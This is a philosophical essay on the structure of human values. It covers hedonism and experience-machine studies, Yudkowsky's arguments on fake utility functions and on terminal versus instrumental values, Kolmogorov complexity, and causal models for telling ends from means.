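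However, Hume's example doesn't show that all reasons end in the same place. A mother may want her daughter to be well only because it's her daughter. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, a point of their children's health was worth about 33 times as much to parents as a point of life satisfaction was to the average respondent. If parents wanted their children's health only for the satisfaction it gave them, one point of it would have to add about 33 points of satisfaction, and three points would take a parent from the bottom of the satisfaction scale almost to the top. The estimates are rough and life satisfaction isn't quite the same as happiness, but these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

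Some hedonists reply that pleasure shapes all our desires, even those that seem to be about something else. Experiments in *Decision making* (Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac, 2007) seem to support this. People rated how pleasant or unpleasant it felt to read various decisions about political and social problems, then chose among the same decisions in a multiple-choice questionnaire. They mostly chose the ones they had rated as pleasant. When asked for the most rational answers, they still favored pleasant ones, though less strongly.

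But people may enjoy reading about a decision because they already favour it. If every preference comes with a pleasant feeling about the preferred option, then "people choose what pleases them" fits any choice, just as a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a person does would. To test hedonism, we need a case where someone can have all the happiness without the thing that usually brings it.

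### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a case in 1974. A machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. In his 1989 version, you would enter for the rest of your life and forget having done so. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

The woman could therefore have all the pleasure of telling jokes to her friends without telling them any. If she wants to tell jokes only for the happiness, she should enter.

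Nozick expected most people to refuse, and they do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 scenario to first-year students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 71% of people refused when given a shorter version.

The reasons the students gave are less convincing. About a third of those who chose reality rejected something the scenario had told them to assume, for example by worrying that the machine might break. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, may also have influenced the choice. People who read the scenario believe they are living in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping the life they have.

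Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, tested this by reversing the choice, in a study published in 2010 and described in The Chronicle of Higher Education. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in a machine, and then asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some students that their real life was in a maximum-security prison and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He told a third group nothing about their real lives. Each group had about 24 students.

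Weijers tried to design a choice in which neither option was the status quo. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had most of his enjoyable experiences. Boris must now choose where to spend the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked the students which option would be best for Boris.

| Choice | Preferred the machine |
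|---|---|
| Enter the machine (Nozick's 1974 scenario) | 16% |
| Leave the machine for prison | 87% |
| Leave the machine for Monaco | 50% |
| Leave the machine for an undescribed real life | 46% |
| Leave the machine for a life "not at all like" the present one | 59% |
| Boris, who has lived half in each | 55% |

Status quo bias seems to be real, but its size is uncertain. The results for Monaco and the undescribed life differ by only one student in groups of 24. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) breaks down the rise of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and Boris's. Removing distractions from the story added 16 points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12. Saying that the stranger had spent half their life in each place, the change that targeted status quo bias most directly, added 12 more.

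Wanting to stay in De Brigard's machine may not be irrational, because a person can reasonably want to keep their friends and familiar places. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves the machine loses every one they have known.

Status quo bias weakens Nozick's evidence that people value reality, but it doesn't support the claim that they value only happiness. Even if the bias explained every refusal and people didn't care about reality as such, they would still be pursuing something besides happiness, since half of De Brigard's students turned down the life of a millionaire in Monaco.

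*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) also points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But real people control the other characters in Second Life, so a woman who told jokes there would still be telling them to someone.

### How much happiness is reality worth?

The Rotman Institute of Philosophy describes the refusals with a simple formula. An experience in the machine is worth as much as the same experience in reality, minus an "illusion cost". If h is happiness and c is the illusion cost, then

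value of a real life = h
value of a life in the machine = h − c

Hedonism requires c to be exactly zero. Suppose Boris's happiness would be 50 in reality and 90 in the machine. Anyone who puts c at less than 40 will send him to the machine, so the 55% who sent him there may still have cared a good deal about reality. Similarly, a person can prefer the machine to prison and still value reality.

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) therefore removed the difference in happiness. In this version, Boris will be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and has had half of his best experiences in each. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

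The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study severely flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. But without that option, hedonists should have split about evenly between the two boxes. Rowland also read people's explanations, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

A more serious objection is that when two lives are equally happy, the slightest consideration can decide between them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this the freebie problem, because choosing reality sacrifices no happiness. Someone who is 99% sure that only happiness matters should still choose reality, in case he is wrong. So Rowland's result is good evidence that few people are certain that c is zero, but it is no evidence of how large c is.

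We can get a rough idea of c by comparing the two Boris studies. About 45% of people chose reality for him when the machine was much more enjoyable, and about 90% did when it wasn't. If the two groups were similar, about 45% of people value reality but would give it up for the extra happiness on offer, and another 45% would not. But the groups weren't very similar, since one was students in New Zealand and the other was people who do online tasks. To measure c properly, we would have to vary the extra happiness until each person had no preference between the machine and reality.

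People may also want something other than reality. In his 2019 talk, Weijers reported that 42% of 140 Americans would accept a place in a machine. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines, and 68% accepted. He concluded that people matter more to us than reality. This is plausible, but a hedonist can explain the result equally well, because life outside with no family or friends would be much less happy.

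In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes a person feel much better but still lets her see the world as it is. The share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. This fits the idea that people object more to losing touch with their surroundings than to getting pleasure artificially, though a pill is also less frightening than the machine's tank.

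Most of these studies tell people to ignore the effects on their families. That makes sense for studying what makes a life good for the person living it, but it's the wrong instruction for writing down everything people value. The encyclopedia treats "I have responsibilities to others" as a distorted answer, along with a philosopher's reply that his girlfriend would be sad. Those answers are among the most useful for writing a utility function, because they name things people want besides their own happiness.

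### Values that don't come from one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) is about people who believe they have found one great principle from which all other values follow. Some of them wanted to program it into an artificial superintelligence. He argues that humans have many values and did not derive them from each other. A mother loves her daughter without first working out that this will promote happiness or anything else. The daughter's love for her mother is different, as is the love between a man and a woman. Evolution produced all of these kinds of love, but their common cause does not give them a common purpose, since people who love their children are rarely trying to spread their genes.

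He also offers a way to tell when people don't believe their own principle. One opponent proposes complexity as the only value, arguing that a superintelligence that wanted complexity would encourage mothers to love their children. But if the opponent valued only complexity, he would have to argue that a mother's love is good because it is complex, and would be worth less if it became simpler. By defending complexity on the grounds that it would lead to love, he shows that he already values the love.

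We can apply Yudkowsky's test to happiness. Someone who recommends pursuing happiness because it leads to deep friendships hasn't shown that friendship is only a means. He needs to say that a friendship that makes no one happy is worthless. Many hedonists are willing to say that. The test therefore shows that some defenders of hedonism are careless, but it doesn't refute the theory.

One commenter on the post recommends trying to compress your morality into as few stated values as possible, then looking for cases where the short version and the full one give different answers. In such cases, the commenter often decided that the full version needed to change. A short list is useful for improving someone's values in this way, but it doesn't describe the values they already have.

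Yudkowsky concludes that we should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits. The existence of many separate values isn't enough to show this, since the names of Frankena's goods fit on one line and fifteen rates of exchange would fit on the next. Whether those two lines completely describe the values depends on how much the reader already knows about friendship and justice.

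### Measuring simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity is a precise measure of how simple an object is, defined as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of 10 bits, so we could describe at most 1,024 utility functions using descriptions exactly 10 bits long.

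For a utility function, the program would take the description of an outcome and return a number. Its length depends on the programming language, but mathematicians proved in the 1960s that this dependence has a limit. Take two universal languages, A and B, meaning that any possible computation can be written in either. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest program for x in A, and K_B(x) for the length in B. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every x,

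K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

and that the same holds, perhaps with a different constant, when A and B change places. To prove it, write an interpreter in A, which is a program that reads and runs programs written in B. Attach it to the front of the shortest B program for x. The result is an A program for x, and it is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.

This makes simplicity nearly objective for very long objects, but the constant can be larger than the whole description we care about. Let H be the utility function that captures everything people value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for H in A is 10 million bits long, while a function that counts only happiness takes 100,000 bits. Now define a language B in which the program 1 means H, and a program that starts with 0 means "run the rest as a program in A". B is universal because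 it can run every A program by adding one bit.

| Utility function | Length in A | Length in B |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness only | 100,000 bits | at most 100,001 bits |
| H, everything people value | 10,000,000 bits | 1 bit |

The happiness function is a hundred times shorter than H in language A, but no function is shorter than H in language B. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for B written in A has to include H, so the constant is at least 9,999,999. A constant of 10 million would hardly matter for a file of 10 trillion bits. But human values are one object of a fixed size, and the theorem allows a single object's description to have any length in some language.

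The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in reasoning about evidence. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the remaining emeralds to be green, we are assuming that "green" is the right word to generalise from, since "grue" would lead us to expect blue ones.

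Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we have to mention a date to define "grue". Let "bleen" mean examined before the date and blue, or not examined before then and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Similarly, H looks long to someone who starts with A, and the word for human good looks basic to someone who starts with B.

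The same trick works on the woman's list. We can define a "groke" as a joke told before 2030 or a sermon delivered in 2030 or later. Anyone can count grokes, so they qualify as a simple quantity. A utility function of "3 × grokes" is as short as "3 × jokes", but nobody has values like that.

One can reasonably object that B still depends on the 10 million bits, because a reader who didn't already know what people value would have to learn all of H before understanding B. So we should choose the language before asking how long the description is, and it should be one that nobody designed around human values. Ordinary programming languages qualify, and an interpreter for one written in another is fairly short. With that condition, Yudkowsky's claim is very plausible. It isn't proven, because no general method can find the shortest program for an object, and our failure to find a short formula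 doesn't show that none exists.

Everyday English isn't neutral. It has words like "friendship" and "cruelty" because its speakers care about those things. "Don't be cruel to Tom" is short only because the listener can already tell a cruel joke from a friendly one. In an exchange about machines that follow instructions, a commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* wrote that "absolute complexity is not relative complexity". Moral principles may seem short because the listener already knows most of what they mean.

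Philosophers disagree about what "happiness" covers. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Fred Feldman's character Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet, gets it, and seems to live well without any sensory pleasure. If a hedonist answers that Stoicus takes pleasure in the quiet, "pleasure" now covers both his calm and the sensation of a warm bath. The paper warns that hedonists may be using one word for a range of different experiences. If they are, they need to specify how to weigh different kinds of pleasure against each other, and whether the pleasure of laughing at someone's stammer counts the same as the rest.

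### Values that do come from one another

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) is the most direct reply to Yudkowsky. It cites *Fake Utility Functions* for the view that human values are irreducibly complex, and says that this view is false. For example, de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can predict this because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone wants, such as health, so a description of the cousin's values does not need a separate entry about scorpions.

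His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and each Impact term is the value o has because it changes the chance of some other outcome x. In the simplest version,

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) · (P(x if o) − P(x if not o))

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 50 to her, and she believes the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%. The vaccination is then worth 50 · 0.06 = 3 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she were already immune, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

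The formula compresses the description of Miriam's values. A table of everything she wants would need separate numbers for vaccinations, clean water, seat belts and an absence of scorpions. The formula derives all these numbers from a few values and her beliefs about the world, including numbers for events that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx argues that researchers have missed this because a utility function records only how much Miriam wants each thing. It can show that she values both being vaccinated and avoiding flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps her avoid flu.

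De Font-Reaulx adds that, according to neuroscience, the brain weighs options in a common currency of subjective value. This doesn't support hedonism, just as shoppers can compare bread and concert tickets in dollars without wanting either for the sake of dollars. He himself says it has turned out to be empirically implausible that basic value consists of pleasure and pain.

De Font-Reaulx's argument works against anyone who thinks that human values are a long list of unrelated items. His example list includes burgers, fast cars, freedom of speech and Liverpool scoring, and some of those surely depend on others. But Yudkowsky was writing about terminal values, such as the loves of parents, children and couples, which he says people don't derive from anything else. These belong in r, which the formula doesn't restrict. It could be zero for everything except happiness, or it could have a thousand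 separate entries. De Font-Reaulx has shown that V can be much shorter than it looks, given a person's beliefs. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that r is long.

De Font-Reaulx could fairly reply that his main question is whether a learner can predict what people want in new situations, and that the exact contents of r hardly matter for scorpions and catastrophes. Almost any plausible r makes a catastrophe bad. But in some new situations, the right prediction depends on what r contains. Suppose one woman gives an evening of jokes 10 points for the pleasure it brings her, and another gives it 4 points for the pleasure and 6 because her real friends are laughing. On every ordinary evening the pleasure and the laughter come together, so both women value the evening at 10 and make the same choices. In the experience machine, the same evening is worth 10 to the first woman and 4 to the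 second.

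## Penicillin for a sister: telling ends from means by cause and effect

The experience machine shows the difference between these two women because it separates their friends' laughter from the pleasure it brings. More generally, if a person wants something only as a means to some effect, the wish should disappear when we remove that effect.

Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), illustrates the difference between ends and means with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, and he wants to save her life. We use the word "want" for both, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he thought it would melt her into a puddle, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

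Yudkowsky makes the distinction precise with a small model of the decision:

- *actions*: give penicillin, or don't
- *outcomes*: the sister lives, or she dies
- *a utility for each outcome*: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies
- *a probability for each outcome, given each action*: she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9. Not giving it has an expected utility of 0.3, so he gives it.

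In this model, outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities. Both are numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity, like wind speeds and temperatures. Programmers would call utilities and expected utilities different types, and some programming languages report an error if you use one type where the other belongs.

Yudkowsky uses the distinction against a philosopher who claims that people care only about their own states of mind. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of a truck's path. The philosopher replies that she must have attached more importance to that decision than to any other. Yudkowsky calls this a type error because the philosopher started with a claim about which outcomes the mother wants and ended with a claim about how she scored her actions. In the model, people always choose the action with the highest score, so the reply would fit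 anything she did.

But the philosopher had a better reply, which was that perhaps the mother gave a lifetime of grief a lower utility than death. This reply makes no type error, because it assigns a utility to an outcome, namely a state of her own mind. To answer it, we would need to know more about her, such as whether she would be equally content to let her son die and take a drug that made her forget him.

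### Putting the means back in

The model contains no instrumental values at all, because its actions lead straight to outcomes. To get them back, we have to add a step in between:

penicillin → infection cleared → sister alive

Suppose penicillin raises the chance of clearing the infection from 1/8 to 7/8, and clearing it raises her chance of survival from 20% to 100%. These numbers give the same 90% and 30% as before. The instrumental values are then

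clearing the infection: (1 − 0.2) · 1 = 0.8
penicillin: (7/8 − 1/8) · 0.8 = 0.6

The 0.6 is also the difference between the two expected utilities, so the extra step hasn't changed the decision.

For Yudkowsky, instrumental values are only a shortcut. Once the brother knows that clearing the infection is worth 0.8, he can compare treatments by how well they clear it, without thinking about survival each time. If he learns that the bacteria are resistant, the value of penicillin falls to 0, but clearing the infection is still worth 0.8. The shortcut can also fail. Someone who wants to drive to the shop for chocolate wants to get into her car, but she won't rip the door off with a steam shovel.

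According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the last link in such a chain adds value to the world. So if doctors found a way to save the sister without the middle steps, nothing of value would be lost.

### Two tests for an end

The counterfactual test is whether someone would still want a thing if it didn't have its effects. The brother wouldn't want to give his sister penicillin if it had no effect on her infection. But he would still want her to live if she were going to move abroad and never speak to him again, and if her survival made no difference to anyone else. By this test, the penicillin is a means to her survival, which he wants as an end.

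Yudkowsky raises an objection to defining ends this way. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while, but he wouldn't give her the penicillin. Since his wish to save her also depends on the consequences, her survival might seem to be a means too.

A man can value his sister's life as an end and still refuse to save her if doing so would also create a black hole that destroys the Earth. The test is whether something keeps its value when we remove its effects, but the black hole adds a terrible one. Suppose saving her has a utility of 1 and losing the Earth has a utility of −1,000,000. Saving her then comes to 1 − 1,000,000, so he is right to refuse. Saving her still has a utility of 1 if we remove the black hole, whereas the penicillin has none if we remove the cure.

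G. E. Moore proposed a different test in 1903. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we ask whether we would judge something to be good if it existed "in absolute isolation". In the strict version, which Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) describes, we imagine a universe that contains only the state in question. Moore was asking what is good, but the brother can use the same test to ask what he wants.

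A universe containing only a dose of penicillin is worth nothing to him, as we would expect. A universe containing only his sister's survival is much harder to judge. She would have no air and no friends, and without a brother she wouldn't be anybody's sister. It is hard to see why anyone would wish for that. The test removes too much, because he wants his sister to live in the world he knows.

Hurka also describes a less strict view, on which a state's intrinsic goodness is its share of the world's total goodness, whatever that share depends on. This view suits the brother better, because his sister's survival can count in full even if its value depends on other things. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm changed the test in another way, which brings it close to the counterfactual test. He asked what attitude would fit the state if we considered it apart from its circumstances or consequences.

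The counterfactual test has problems too. Suppose the doctor tests the sister's blood. The brother might hope for a clear result even if nobody would ever act on it, because it would indicate that she is well. His wish survives when we remove the result's effects, but a clear result is plainly not an end. To get the right answer, we also have to hold her health fixed, and then he stops caring about the result. In general, the answer depends on what we hold fixed and at what level, just as the value of the woman's jokes depended on whether she had company.

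### A causal condition on utilities

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes an exact rule about what to hold fixed. It uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. The direct effects of a variable are its "children", and everything that leads to it, directly or through other variables, is one of its "ancestors". The value that x adds when we already have y is

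u(x | y) = u(x and y) − u(y)

The condition is that, for every variable X and every set N of other variables that are neither ancestors nor children of X,

u(X | children of X, and N) = u(X | children of X)

wherever the person has utilities for these combinations. In other words, once we fix the direct effects of something, nothing except its own causes can change how much it adds.

The rule is the mirror image of the causal Markov condition, a standard principle about probability which says that once we fix a variable's direct causes, only its effects carry further information about it. Vassend describes probability as flowing downstream, from causes to effects, and value as flowing upstream, from effects to causes.

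In the brother's chain, the only child of "penicillin" is "infection cleared", and the only other variable is "sister alive", which isn't an ancestor of penicillin. The condition therefore requires that

u(penicillin | cleared, alive) = u(penicillin | cleared)

If we already know that the infection has cleared, learning that she is alive doesn't change what the penicillin adds. The condition places no limits on the other two variables, because everything else in the chain is either a child or an ancestor of each. The utility of the whole chain is then a sum:

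u(penicillin, cleared, alive) = u(alive) + u(cleared | alive) + u(penicillin | cleared)

For the brother, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0. If the injection hurts, the last term might be −0.01. Each term measures what a variable adds after we count its direct effects, so this is a version of the counterfactual test. A pure means has a term of zero, though it may still matter a lot because of what it causes.

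This is also a way to factor a utility function. Vassend's main example is a graph of eight variables about a patient who may receive an antibiotic. If all eight are yes-or-no, a full table would need 2⁸ = 256 utilities. The causal method needs at most 64 questions, because no variable in the graph has more than two children. The resulting function isn't strictly additive, since each term can involve a variable together with its direct effects. But we can use medical knowledge to decide which interactions to look for, whereas Chajewska and Koller had to search for them in people's answers.

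The condition applies only to utilities, not to expected utilities. Suppose the sister may be allergic to penicillin. The allergy matters to whether her brother should give it to her, because it raises the chance of a bad reaction. But once we specify whether the infection cleared and whether she had a reaction, the allergy makes no difference to what the penicillin adds to utility.

Vassend presents this as a condition that rational people should often satisfy, and derives it from three assumptions. The most debatable is that the value of an intervention depends only on its effects. The condition also requires the graph to include every effect that two of its variables share. For example, the value of orange juice may seem unrelated to your medication until you learn that the two together have a nasty side effect. Nobody can be sure they have found every such effect, and Vassend treats the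 requirement as a working assumption. The condition applies only to things that can be causes or effects, so it doesn't cover questions such as whether utilitarianism is true.

The condition doesn't specify which terms are zero, and this is the more serious limit for telling ends from means. The method Vassend describes for drawing a decision diagram from a causal graph starts from a list of the variables that have value of their own, so the brother still has to say what his ends are.

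A term that isn't zero is also ambiguous. It may mean that something is valued as an end, or that the graph leaves out one of its effects. In one of Vassend's calculations, whose numbers are only illustrative, giving the antibiotic adds 5 points when the patient gets relief and has no bad reaction. Hardly anyone wants an antibiotic for its own sake, so the 5 points might stand for an effect missing from the graph, such as protection against a second infection.

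### Adding her years of experience

The same doubt applies to the sister's survival. Suppose we extend the chain by one step:

penicillin → infection cleared → sister alive → her years of experience

If she recovers, she can expect another 40 years. Consider three brothers who each give a utility of 1 to her recovering and living those years, and 0 to her death. They give different utilities to her surviving in a permanent coma.

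| Outcome | First brother | Second brother | Third brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She lives, with 40 years of experience | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She lives, with no further experience | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

If we fix her years of experience at zero, her survival adds no utility for the first brother, so he wants it only as a means to her experience. The second brother wants it as an end, and the third wants it mostly as a means but partly as an end. But in the shorter chain, where a coma isn't a separate outcome, all three have the same utility function, and her survival looks like an end for each.

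The shorter chain also hides a type error. Suppose 5% of patients who survive this illness remain in a coma. The first brother should then value "sister alive" at 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95. The model treats this expected utility as the utility of an outcome. Leonard Savage noticed in the 1950s that an outcome in a small model is usually a gamble in a more detailed one.

Vassend's condition doesn't determine which chain to use, because both satisfy it. The requirement about shared effects is usually read as applying to effects that two variables reach by separate routes. The infection affects her experience only through her survival, so the shorter chain counts as complete.

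A commenter on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* suspected that this happens everywhere. A chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores the position it reaches, but that position isn't special. A "terminal" value may likewise be just the point where a person stops calculating. Someone replied that a chess player's only terminal values are wins, losses and draws, because the game ends there. That is true of chess, but no rule determines where the effects of saving the sister end. Another commenter accepted this and valued only chains of effects that go on indefinitely. On that view, neither her survival nor her experience would be an end.

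### Which variables should the graph contain?

Philosophers who study causal models call a general version of this difficulty the problem of variable choice. A well-known example, from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, is total cholesterol. It combines two kinds of cholesterol, one that raises the risk of heart disease and one that they assume lowers it. Raising someone's total cholesterol by ten points therefore has no definite effect on that risk unless we specify which kind to raise. James Woodward suggests, among other things, choosing variables that we could set in a well-defined way and independently of each other.

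Like total cholesterol, "sister alive" covers states with very different effects, such as being awake and being in a coma. This is a good reason to add her experience to the graph. But the new variable isn't fully independent of the old one, since she can't have experience without being alive. Her experience might even be part of her life rather than an effect of it. In that case there should be no causal arrow between them, and Vassend's condition doesn't apply.

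Woodward's advice is about finding variables that help us predict and control things, which may not be the ones a person cares about. For a utility function, a more natural place to stop is where splitting outcomes further wouldn't change the brother's preferences. He would want to know whether his sister's years of experience are happy or miserable, but probably not which hand she writes with. If he reaches that point, his answer about what is terminal doesn't just depend on where he happened to stop drawing, though he could still describe the same outcomes with different variables, which is a separate problem. But to get there, he has to know what he would want in situations he has never faced.

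### Frying pans and Lincoln's pen

All of this assumes that a thing's value comes either from itself or from its effects. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers have treated two separate distinctions as one. One is between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between value that depends only on the thing itself and value that depends on its relation to other things. In one of her examples, people can value a gorgeously enamelled frying pan for its own sake, but they wouldn't if frying pans had no role in their lives.

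Korsgaard points out that confusing the two distinctions makes people think that anything whose value depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. The counterfactual test has a similar problem. Suppose the woman doesn't care about jokes that nobody enjoys. If we take away the enjoyment, her wish to tell jokes disappears, so the test counts the jokes as a means. But she may want them for their own sake, on the condition that people enjoy them.

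We can distinguish the two by giving her the enjoyment another way. Let J be 1 if she tells jokes and H be 1 if everyone has a good time.

jokes as a means: U = H
jokes as an end with a condition: U = H + JH

In both cases, jokes without enjoyment are worth nothing. But if everyone will have a good time anyway, the jokes add 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. So a utility function can represent Korsgaard's conditional ends as an interaction between two quantities. It can't represent the claim that every end must be valuable in isolation, but there seems to be little reason to want that claim.

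Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, goes further and argues that something may be valuable for its own sake partly because it was useful. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Many people would want it to survive even in a sealed vault, where it could have no further effects. By the counterfactual test, the pen is therefore an end, even though it would be an ordinary pen in an otherwise empty universe.

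Vassend's condition allows the causes of something to affect its value, so the signing can add to the pen's value if people kept the pen because of it. But if the pen survived by chance at the back of a drawer, the signing didn't cause its survival. Oddly, the condition then implies that, once we hold fixed the effects of the pen's survival, such as the awe of visitors, it makes no difference whether Lincoln ever used it. Anyone who would rather save the real pen than an ordinary one that moved visitors just as much has to reject the condition in this case. Since Vassend claims only that people should often satisfy the condition, this case limits it but doesn't refute it.

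The philosopher W. D. Ross would have said that the pen matters only as part of a fact that is valuable for its own sake, such as the fact that the pen used to free the slaves still exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, think the reverse, that we care about the fact only because we care about the pen. They add that people are drawn to views like Ross's because they assume that valuing something means preferring or promoting it.

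Ross's critics may well be right about how people feel, since a person can cherish a pen or a sister, and it would be strange to cherish a fact. But a utility function represents only preferences between outcomes, and an outcome already includes whether the pen still exists. People who disagree about whether Ross is right can therefore have the same utility function.

### Money that becomes an end

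In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill observed that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself. He said that money has become part of their happiness, and that the same can happen with power, fame and virtue. This seems to blur the line between means and ends, because something people first want as a means can become an end.

The simplest reply is that people change. The history of a wish doesn't determine what kind of wish it is now. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, in *Terminal Value*, give the example of friendship and curiosity, which began as means to passing on genes and are now ends. (A learner that receives rewards for a means may go the same way.)

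It can still be hard to tell whether a means has become an end. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests that the brain stores its estimate of what something is worth and rarely recalculates it. Someone who saves money out of habit and someone who loves money would then behave alike on most days, but they would behave differently if the government announced that all banknotes would become worthless the next day. The first would spend what he could and forget about the rest, while the second might still want to keep his banknotes.

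Mill's own wording is more troublesome because he was a hedonist. Moore objected that coins can't be part of a feeling of pleasure. Mill could answer that he meant the pleasure of owning money, but then the miser wants the pleasure for its own sake, and the money is a means again. If Mill meant that the miser wants the money itself, then "happiness" means whatever people want for its own sake, and hedonism is no longer a claim about anything in particular.

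### Ends that become means again

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that ends and means form a continuum. In his view, the solution to one problem is the source of the next, so an end in one situation becomes a means in another. He therefore thought it a mistake to make a permanent list of ends. While the sister is being treated, her recovery is the brother's end. By spring, her recovery may be a means to her going back to work, and by summer, her work may be a means to paying for their mother's care.

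Something can be both an end and a means, though, as de Font-Reaulx's formula allows. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley therefore made the stronger claim that nothing has value for its own sake. He argued that we could never know that anything has such value, so the idea can play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that not knowing whether something has a value wouldn't show that it doesn't.

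There is also a mathematical difficulty with the claim that a person wants things only as means. In a finite causal graph without loops, some variable has no effects. If she wants nothing for its own sake, that variable is worth nothing to her. The variables that affect only it are then worth nothing either, and so on back through the graph until every variable is worthless to her.

Loops don't help much. Suppose the sister wants to be healthy only so that she can work, and wants to work only so that she can stay healthy. Let h be how much better it is for her to be healthy than ill, and let w be how much better it is to have work than not. If each raises the chance of the other by 50 percentage points, then

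h = 0.5w
w = 0.5h

and so h = 0.25h, which is true only if h = 0. An endless chain of means could avoid this, but only if the later links were worth more and more. If each step succeeds half the time, each link has to be worth twice as much as the one before it.

Dewey's better argument is about how people choose. He retold a comic story by Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want pork. Their mistake, according to Dewey, is to value the pork without considering what they lose by getting it this way. This is a good objection to anyone who consults only a list of ends, but it doesn't apply to a utility function over complete outcomes, because "pork and no house" is a different outcome from "pork and a house", just as saving the sister is a different outcome if a black hole follows.

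But Dewey also thought that people find out what they want by trying to get it. During months of nursing, the brother may discover that he cares about his sister's independence more than he had realised. A utility function he wrote down before she fell ill would then be out of date, and so would his view of which parts of her life are ends and which are means.

Vassend's graphs don't allow loops, but we can draw Dewey's continuum without any by giving each variable a date. The sister's health in January leads to her work in March, which leads to her health in June. Each is a means to the next, and some may also be ends. The brother still has to end the graph somewhere, and the last variable will have no effects in it, so any value he gives that variable will look like value for its own sake.

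## One friendship described in two vocabularies: does the language decide what is terminal?

The brother with the penicillin had to decide where to end his causal graph, but a definition of terminal values that people sometimes use in online discussions needs no graph. Under this definition, a person's terminal values are the terms of her utility function. If the function is U = A + B, then A and B are her terminal values, and she wants everything else as a means to one of them.

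Consider a man who cares only about his free time. He spends h hours a week with friends and a hours alone, and his utility function is

U = 2h + a

By this definition he has two terminal values, friendship and solitude. Now let T be his total free time, h + a. Since a = T − h, we can also write

U = 2h + (T − h) = T + h

A week with three hours of friends and four of solitude scores 2 · 3 + 4 = 10 on the first formula and 7 + 3 = 10 on the second. The two formulas also give the same score for every other week, and therefore for every gamble. But under the second, his terminal values are free time and friendship, and solitude is no longer one of them. If we use T and a instead, friendship disappears and solitude becomes something he dislikes.

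| Variables | Utility function | What he seems to want for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| h and a | 2h + a | friendship and solitude |
| T and h | T + h | free time and friendship |
| T and a | 2T − a | free time, and not being alone |

An extra hour with friends is worth 2 to him if we hold a fixed, because the hour comes out of his working week. It is worth 1 if we hold T fixed, because it replaces an hour alone, which was already worth 1. Both numbers are correct, so we can't say how much an hour with friends is worth to him until we say what it replaces. Likewise, solitude is good for him compared with work and bad compared with company.

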